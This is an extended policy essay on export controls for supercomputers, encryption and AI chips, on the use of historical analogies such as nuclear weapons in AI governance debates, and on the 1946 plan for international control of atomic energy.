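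They turned these conditions into a test by comparing two speeds. The first was the speed below which computers had become too small, too numerous and too easy to buy through dealers to control. The second was the speed that important military uses required. A limit makes sense only if it falls between the two. In mid-1995 they estimated the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses started at about 7,000, and another group of operational uses, such as detailed battlefield weather forecasts, started at about 10,000. There was still room for a useful limit, but they expected the uncontrollable level to reach 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000.

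The government raised the limit repeatedly. The first two rows below give the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer under the agreement with Japan. The later rows give the speed above which civilian buyers in "Tier 3" countries needed an American licence. The Clinton administration used this term for countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced or agreed | Limit in MTOPS |
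|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) attributes that month's increase to rapid technological advances. McLoughlin and Fergusson say an ordinary new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which is 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a "supercomputer".

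Clusters added to the difficulty created by faster processors. Engineers were learning to link cheap machines so that they worked as one computer, but the export limit applied to each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, called the control system ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from freely available parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. One Indian facility on an American blacklist of suspected weapons developers was advertising its own cluster design. Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single machines, because running one without a manufacturer's software took a lot of manual work.

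Some of GAO's earlier findings point the other way. Its *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that Tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competition there. This does not really contradict the Stanford study, because a country can have no rival suppliers and still be unable to control a product that thousands of its own dealers sell. But it suggests that commercial pressure made the government give up some control earlier than it had to. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded in 1998 that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

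Enforcement after a sale was poor. Russia evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre in the same town only after two years of negotiations. China did not let American officials check on exported computers until 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 checks there were overdue and that the Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

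By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A better unit could not solve the problem of clusters, because buyers could link machines together after purchase.

### Encryption

The encryption controls of the 1990s failed faster because the product was information. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Web browsers therefore came in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else.

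In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, supporters had PGP's source code printed as a book, which the Constitution protected as speech, and foreign programmers scanned the pages.

Computers were also getting better at guessing keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using his institution's computers. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The US government gave up most of its restrictions in January 2000.

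The policy probably delayed the worldwide use of strong encryption by several years, which was useful to American intelligence. It also did lasting damage, because developers never fully removed the weak export keys. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using them. For AI, this history is more relevant to controlling open-weight models, which are as easy to copy as encryption software, than to controlling chips.

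### What replaced COCOM

COCOM dissolved in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including fast computers. Its members maintain common lists, report their sales of sensitive goods twice a year, and notify one another within 60 days when they refuse a licence for the most sensitive items.

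Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot block each other's sales, as COCOM's members could. If one member refuses to sell a computer to a suspicious customer, another may sell that customer the same machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the arrangement does not ban this "undercutting" and does not target specific countries. Members must also agree unanimously to change the lists. Russia is a member and China is not, so Wassenaar is poorly suited to a dispute in which the United States wants to restrict both. The arrangement can make national rules more alike when governments already want similar things, and it can warn them about suspicious buyers.

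### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence and restricted the machines used to make advanced chips. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as a continuation of Cold War policy that went further than before, because the Biden administration wanted to widen the technological gap as much as possible.

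Like the controls on supercomputers, the chip controls needed a speed limit. It is measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just by working with shorter numbers. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. The 2022 limit was 4,800, and it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed.

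Nvidia responded by making the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which surprised many Americans in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Chips with high performance density now needed a licence if their TPP was 1,600 or more. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials feared Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Earlier regulators had raised their limits when faced with the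 same problem of clusters, but BIS lowered its limit.

A lower limit covers more ordinary products. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that three general-purpose processors from the company Tachyum and a chip designed by Tesla might need a full licence for sale to China, and that 13 of Intel's data-centre processors might need a simpler one. Designers were adding AI features to processors that had other uses. If this continues, BIS will have to choose between restricting a large market and raising its limit, as the American government did in the 1990s.

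The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help to stop China from making its own chips, because companies in those two countries build much of the equipment. The Dutch government had withheld licences for ASML's EUV machines since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted the best machines of the previous generation, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment. Neither country joined the American rules when they were introduced in October 2022, and Mondaq describes part of the American update a year later as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The three governments thus did outside the Wassenaar Arrangement what its 42 members would never have agreed on, but no treaty obliges any of them to continue.

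### From country quotas to rented chips

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have given eighteen allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, allowed almost none to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set a quota for every other country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, or roughly 50,000 leading chips. A government could double its quota by making certain commitments to the United States. The plan also covered the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced unpublished models.

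This rule was the closest any government has come to rationing computing power worldwide, and the United States imposed it without the consent of the countries it affected. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that Poland and the Baltic states, NATO allies in the restricted middle group, would resent it bitterly. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

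Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with a TPP just low enough to avoid them. But TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which argued for a ban, calculated that the H20 ran models 20% faster than the banned H100. The administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

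The H200 is a far better chip, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for it case by case. The Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives the new ceiling as a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the original 2022 limit, with a separate limit on memory speed. Buyers have to provide security plans and promise not to let restricted parties use the chips remotely. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* objects that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China, so Chinese companies would be enforcing the conditions on themselves. The policy also includes a 25% charge on sales, which makes it harder to present the controls as purely a security measure.

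Chinese companies could also rent computing power. They could not buy an H100, but they could pay for time on one in a Malaysian data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance".

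BIS addressed this in its rule of 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a company based in China, or in another embargoed country, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take more than 20 years to train Grok 4, so the limit is well below what a leading developer uses.

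The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites. This would be of little use for training a leading model but enough for answering users' requests. The rule also exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

Unlike most export controls, the rule can affect chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of a foreign data centre must get permission before using covered chips to start such a service. Suppliers must check who owns the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume the supplier knows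 of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except those to American companies that report monthly.

BIS will decide on data-centre licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the effect will depend on how many it grants. Its claim that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023 is also contentious. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS had never clearly said so, and many companies had built businesses on the opposite assumption.

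### Have the chip controls worked?

The controls have had a large effect on hardware. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and of China's share of the world's AI compute indicate that China is short of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not, and he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

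Smugglers have made up part of China's shortfall in AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the true number is essentially unknown. The central estimate would be significant compared with Huawei's output, but small compared with the millions of chips that American companies were buying.

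The effect on models is smaller. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that combines many tests, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei's more recent estimate of six to twelve months is within that range. In late 2025, Epoch also found that open-weight models from all countries lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. These comparisons may understate the gap in practical ability because they rely on public tests, on which a developer can do well by imitating another company's model.

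Why has so large a gap in hardware produced such a short delay? Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of g each year. Even with no new chips, the rival can match the leader's present models after

delay in years = log R / log g

The United States has about seven times as much recently acquired compute as China. If g is 3, which is plausible but uncertain, the delay is about 21 months. The actual delay is shorter because China also gets new chips, rents others abroad and learns from published research and models. By the same formula, tighter controls that cut China's compute by another factor of ten would add only about two years to the delay.

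The controls also cannot explain the whole lag, because American companies led in AI before 2022 and had more money to spend. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy chips, but they would probably be closer to American models, because Chinese developers describe a shortage of chips.

China has invested heavily in substitutes. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The first phase dates from 2014, so China wanted its own chip industry well before the current controls. The controls have strengthened that motive and given Chinese manufacturers a protected market, since companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. CSIS judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind in early 2025. Huawei will have difficulty catching up without EUV machines, but the controls become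 less effective with each stage of the supply chain that China learns to replace.

### Time, and what to do with it

Export controls on computing have usually only delayed the countries they target. In the 1990s the delay was probably a few years for the fastest machines and close to nothing for ordinary ones. For AI it may be months, or perhaps a year or two if BIS enforces its new rule strictly. The delay is valuable if safety researchers or diplomats need a short period in which the leader can slow down without losing its lead, but much less so if American companies use the time to go faster.

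Whether the controls also make an agreement more likely depends on how governments use them. They create some of what an agreement would need, namely units of measurement, licensing offices, and now records of who is renting large amounts of computing power. They also give the United States something to trade. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes how BIS suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after trade talks with China. The suspension shows that controls are negotiable, but it was part of a trade deal and did nothing to make AI safer.

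Export controls make an agreement harder when their only purpose is to deny chips to a rival. A country that expects to be cut off builds its own supply chain, and each success reduces the number of suppliers whose cooperation could enforce a limit. The country also has reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another attempt to keep it behind. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls American officials presented as narrow have spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. He works for a consultancy that advises on technology policy in China, but the growth he describes is easy to see in the rules. Chinese officials cannot tell what they would have to do to end the controls, so the controls give them no reason to change their behavior.

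The supercomputer agreement of 1984 offers a better model than COCOM for this purpose, because it let some doubtful customers buy supercomputers if they accepted supervision. After the Soviet collapse, *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by American and Russian specialists, proposed combining controls with cooperation on civilian uses to build confidence and reduce the need for controls. The H200 policy allows sales without supervision. If the United States instead offered chips to China on condition that inspectors could check how they were used, China would have a reason to accept limits and keep to them, because breaking them would end its access to the chips. It would probably demand the right to inspect American data centres in return, which no export control has granted.

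## How are comparisons with other technologies used in the debate on AI?

Many arguments in the debate on AI rely on analogies with earlier technologies, including the idea that the supercomputer agreement of 1984 could guide a bargain over AI chips. In 2023 OpenAI called for an agency like the IAEA to oversee AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea, according to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Other people want a Manhattan Project for AI, or the kind of open development that produced the internet. All of these advocates reason that AI resembles an earlier technology, so similar treatment would have similar results.

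### What makes a comparison strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument by analogy. A known case, the source, shares some features with a new case, the target. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In the supercomputer example, the source is the 1980s supercomputer market and the target is today's AI chip market. In both, a few allied countries control the supply. Some supercomputer buyers accepted round-the-clock supervision, so AI chip buyers might accept it too.

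Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. In the encyclopedia's example, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

The strength of a comparison depends on whether the shared features caused the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a requirement for any good analogy in science. According to the encyclopedia, her requirement is "arguably too restrictive", because a strong correlation can support an analogy before anyone knows the cause. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in the laboratory and lightning and electricity already agreed in twelve other respects, including colour and smell. Governments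 cannot test lessons from the Cold War as Franklin could test his prediction, and one or two historical cases do not establish a correlation, so anyone who draws a lesson from them needs some account of what caused the outcome.

British judges have long applied a test of this kind. In a 1932 case about a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when the customer has no chance to inspect the product. Later judges extended the rule to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. They did not apply it when a faulty crane hurt a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Only the chance to inspect was relevant, even though a lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer.

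Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different sets of things, so the things compared need not look alike. AI chips and enriched uranium are physically different, but the comparison works if chips are a scarce and essential input to a dangerous AI model, as enriched uranium is to a bomb.

The supercomputer comparison only partly passes this test. Buyers accepted supervision because they could not get a supercomputer elsewhere. Most countries that want leading AI chips are in the same position, but China makes some of its own and has discouraged its companies from buying certain Nvidia chips. The precedent is therefore better evidence that Malaysia would accept supervised sales than that China would.

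### How policymakers choose their cases

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that leaders use history to think as well as to sell decisions they have already made. He studied the 1965 American decision to fight in Vietnam. President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Those who thought of Korea expected American troops to save the south, but also feared that too heavy an attack on the north would bring in China. This helps explain why Johnson sent troops but limited the bombing.

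George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had an unstable government and faced a guerrilla war. These differences affected whether troops could succeed, but Ball lost the argument.

*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies Khong's ideas to the Obama administration and describes two mental shortcuts that officials use to choose a comparison. They pick a case that comes easily to mind, or one that superficially resembles the present. Nuclear weapons are an obvious choice on both counts when the subject is a powerful and frightening technology.

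Historians often complain about careless analogies. According to FPRI (2016), an American foreign-policy institute, policymakers complain in return that scholars are better at condemning officials than at telling them how to use history well. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard, tried to offer such guidance in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then to list its similarities to and differences from the past case before considering what to do.

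One example is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at an American army base, health officials recalled the 1918 pandemic and persuaded President Ford to offer vaccination to the whole country. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated, several hundred later developed a rare paralysing illness, and the epidemic never came. The officials knew that the virus resembled the one of 1918, but not whether it would spread widely or kill many people. A written list of what they knew and did not know would have made that uncertainty hard to overlook.

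### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then checked their references for more. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that made no recommendations, did not engage enough with a nuclear case, or only proposed extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

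This selection limits what the review can show. Someone who thinks the comparison is useless has little reason to study a nuclear case in depth and derive recommendations from it, so most of the 43 works probably come from people who expected to learn something. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but not of whether nuclear history is a better guide than aviation history.

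Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works examine the years when physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and the first attempts to control it. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research until shortly before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind.
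- **International security.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack if both would perish. In their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", no state makes a bid for dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.
- **Institutions and agreements.** Researchers ask whether the IAEA or arms control treaties could serve as models. Most of them stress the limits of the IAEA model, and many prefer to combine parts of several institutions.
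- **Domestic safety.** Here the models are the regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Wasil and colleagues would require AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance.

Early works comparing AI with nuclear technology often concentrated on the 1940s, while recent ones more often look at later inspections and treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the most relevant precedent changes before researchers finish studying it.

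The researchers justify the comparison by pointing out that AI and nuclear technology both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could do enormous harm. They also name differences: AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead the work, compliance is harder to check, and there is no agreement on the danger like the one governments reached after Hiroshima. Because the similarities are mostly reasons to want control and the differences are mostly reasons it might fail, the comparison supports the claim that AI needs international attention more than it supports any particular scheme for providing it.

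Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful without supplying a template. Researchers draw on it for concepts such as deterrence and for warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Because statesmen once discussed such radical plans, it is also easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

She is most convincing about the radical plans. An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it is likely to be right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt during the Second World War, which is reason enough to discuss the same idea for AI.

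Concepts and warnings borrowed from other technologies depend more on how similar those technologies are to AI than Hatz allows. Ord's warning about secrecy applies only if AI secrets leak about as easily as the secrets of the atomic bomb did. Mutual assured destruction deterred both superpowers because each was nearly certain that the other could strike back. A state planning to sabotage a rival's AI project would first have to know that the project existed, where it was and how far it had got. A government that applied mutual assured destruction to AI and expected the same stability could be badly wrong.

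### Is AI too unlike a weapon?

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. They also say that private companies play a far larger part in AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that governments develop, maintain and guard nuclear weapons themselves. Scientists in government programmes helped shape arms control, while many of today's AI experts have commercial interests that could distort their advice. McNamara still thinks that governments can learn from how the superpowers reduced risks step by step, each in response to the other. He also reports that some experts think talk of nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers, such as the failure of AI that runs a country's infrastructure.

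The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is decisive against treating all AI as a weapon. It is weaker against a comparison with nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment, and weaker still against the narrow comparison between AI chips and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The 2024 research report on computing power makes that narrow comparison and acknowledges its limits, as Hatz notes. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and publishing a trained model has no close parallel in nuclear history.

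The role of private companies in a technology depends partly on law. In 1946 Congress made the US government the sole owner of fissionable material, which effectively kept companies out of nuclear power until Congress changed the law in 1954. A government could in principle take similar control of AI chips, but this would be far harder, because companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the industry, whereas the nuclear power industry did not yet exist in 1946.

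Robert Trager raised a different objection in 2023, telling CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit the development of a technology they considered very important to their security and had no military substitute for. If he is right, a close resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons would be discouraging.

### Four technologies, three possible futures

Nuclear weapons are only one of the technologies that AI is compared with. A working paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center on how to regulate AI uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet instead. Leaving out nuclear weapons makes ordinary regulation look like the natural place to start.

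Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI, and also because they differ from one another. For each, he considers how dangerous it is, whether it has military uses, how much it costs to enter the field, and whether there is something physical to control. His conclusion is conditional, because nobody knows which of these features AI will have:

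| If AI turns out to be | The most useful precedent is | Governments would then |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that they can monitor | Nuclear technology | Build an international system of control |
| Of little danger | The internet | Fund research and leave most standards to engineers |
| Dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering | Work with researchers on shared rules |

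People who want AI to be open favor the comparison with the internet. In 2023, Mozilla published a statement calling for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as the way to make AI safe. Vermeer replies that the internet's early designers faced no obvious threat to human safety, and that competitors and hostile states may not cooperate as those designers did. He also uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change while it is new and its effects are unknown, but hard to change once they are clear.

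Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. Software was hard to contain, but he thinks the loss of consent also contributed to the failure of controls. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, tried to stop public funding of encryption research. When an official warned that a scientific conference would break arms-export rules, Congress held hearings. The NSA then negotiated limited security reviews with universities. This consensus collapsed as banks and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

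In genetic engineering, one attempt by scientists to halt research succeeded and another failed. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The field was small and the dispute was mainly about laboratory safety. From 2015 scientists called for a similar halt to making heritable changes to human embryos. By then the field was larger and the disagreements were also ethical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

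Vermeer infers that a moratorium on AI would fail unless people agreed on the danger. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, and even many signatories ignored it. He adds that a serious incident might change this. Anthropic postponed a training run after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits his prediction, though a delay by one company is much less than a moratorium.

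Vermeer's results depend on how he defines each technology. He can count genetic engineering as having no military use only because he treats biological weapons separately. He also groups bombs and power stations as "nuclear technology", although governments have dealt with them very differently.

### One precedent, opposite conclusions

People who agree on a precedent may still disagree about its lesson. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, by which it meant a large, well-funded national effort. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, says others take the same project as a reason to control information strictly. The essay draws nearly the opposite lesson, that secrecy did great harm. When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers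 and took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war, officials used secrecy rules against their critics and strained relations with Britain, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb.

The essay also suggests that too much secrecy may have accelerated the arms race. This is hard to establish, because Soviet spies were also supplying information and Stalin had enough reason to want a bomb after Hiroshima. But the three readings can all be partly true, since each explains a different outcome. Money and coordination help explain why the United States built the bomb so quickly, but that does not mean a similar effort would make AI safe.

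People have drawn opposite lessons for AI from the nuclear arms race. McNamara reports that President Putin likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme and predicted that the leading power in AI would dominate the world, which is an argument for racing. McNamara uses the nuclear arms race to warn against unrestrained competition.

Asilomar is also used to support different conclusions. Many people cite it as proof that scientists can govern dangerous research themselves. Issues in Science and Technology points to what happened next in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. The mayor called a public hearing, and a citizens' board spent months questioning scientists under the threat of a complete ban. In 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, and it later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. If public scrutiny made the rules acceptable,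 a meeting of AI researchers would leave out the more important part of the precedent.

### Can a metaphor change policy?

Comparisons also influence people who never explicitly argue from them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, electricity and a weapon of mass destruction. Maas identifies five stages at which analogies can influence policy: which inventions engineers pursue, which effects researchers study, which problems governments take up, which remedies they consider and how courts apply the law.

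Calling AI a "product" makes product-safety law seem suitable, although such law does little about dangers during development. American courts may have to decide whether a chatbot is like a search engine. If it is, the company behind it may have some protection from lawsuits over what the chatbot writes. Proposals for new institutions also imply comparisons. Asking for an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI implies that AI is like nuclear material, while asking for a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, implies that it is a scientific project for states to share.

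Much of the evidence that metaphors affect policy comes from histories in which their influence is hard to separate from that of interests. The US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and later set up a Cyber Command, but it might have wanted one whatever the internet was called. An experiment from 2011 provides better evidence of cause and effect. Participants favoured tougher policing more when crime was described as a "beast" than when it was described as a "virus", although most favoured it in both cases. Metaphors probably matter most when people have no firm opinion, and many still have none about AI.

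Metaphors for AI change quickly. The blog Making Science Public (2025) catalogued them in August 2024, when most expressed wonder or usefulness. Barely a year later, it found that they had shifted and that dozens of new studies had appeared.

### Features to compare

A more reliable method is to compare the features that affect whether control can work. Inspectors can find violations if the inputs are visible, and agreement is easier to reach if there are few actors. When a technology has high civilian value, countries give up more by restraining it. Agreed evidence of harm gives governments a reason to accept that loss, but in 2023 there was little such evidence about AI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who then sat on OpenAI's board, asked CyberScoop whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe first.

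Whether a technology can still be controlled after a single leak depends on how easily it can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts published AI models with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

AI chips resemble fissile material mainly in that few organisations can make them and they are hard to copy, and differ from it most in civilian value. The models trained on them are closer to GM seeds, because a user can reproduce them without the original maker. Nuclear precedents are therefore more relevant to controlling the supply of chips than to recovering a published model, and they are of little help in persuading governments to give up something so profitable.

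| Feature | Fissile material | Power reactors | GM seeds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Most production plants are large, but states have hidden some | Large sites that take years to build | Look like other seeds, so inspectors need laboratory tests | Large data centres are visible from space, but loose chips are easy to smuggle |
| Number of actors | Mainly governments, nine of them with nuclear weapons | About 30 countries operate them and a few companies build them | A few large companies and millions of farmers | Five main designers, one dominant manufacturer and many buyers |
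| Civilian value | Small for weapons-grade material | Large, though other sources also supply electricity | Large for some crops, though farmers can use other seeds | Very large, with no good substitute for advanced AI |
| Agreed evidence of harm | Strong since Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Accidents are well documented, but people dispute the remaining risk | Weak for the health effects of approved crops, and disputed for wider effects | Real incidents in 2026, but no agreement on the risk of catastrophe |
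| Ease of copying | Impossible to copy, and difficult to produce | Very difficult | Easy where plants produce usable seed | Very difficult for chips, almost free for the models trained on them |

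## What did international control of nuclear weapons achieve?

Attempts at international control of nuclear weapons have had very different results. A 1946 plan to put all dangerous nuclear activity under the United Nations failed within months. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, partly through treaties, but the last of those treaties expired in February 2026.

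### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The American government needed a proposal for the commission, so a State Department committee under Dean Acheson sought a plan from five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

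*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) argued that inspectors alone could not enforce a promise to use atomic energy peacefully. If every country had its own uranium mines and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the output. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run every refinery, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Under this plan, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", so anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

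Countries could still run research reactors and, in time, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is technically impossible, although people at the time believed it would work. The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that its staff would recognise a new danger before anyone else. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

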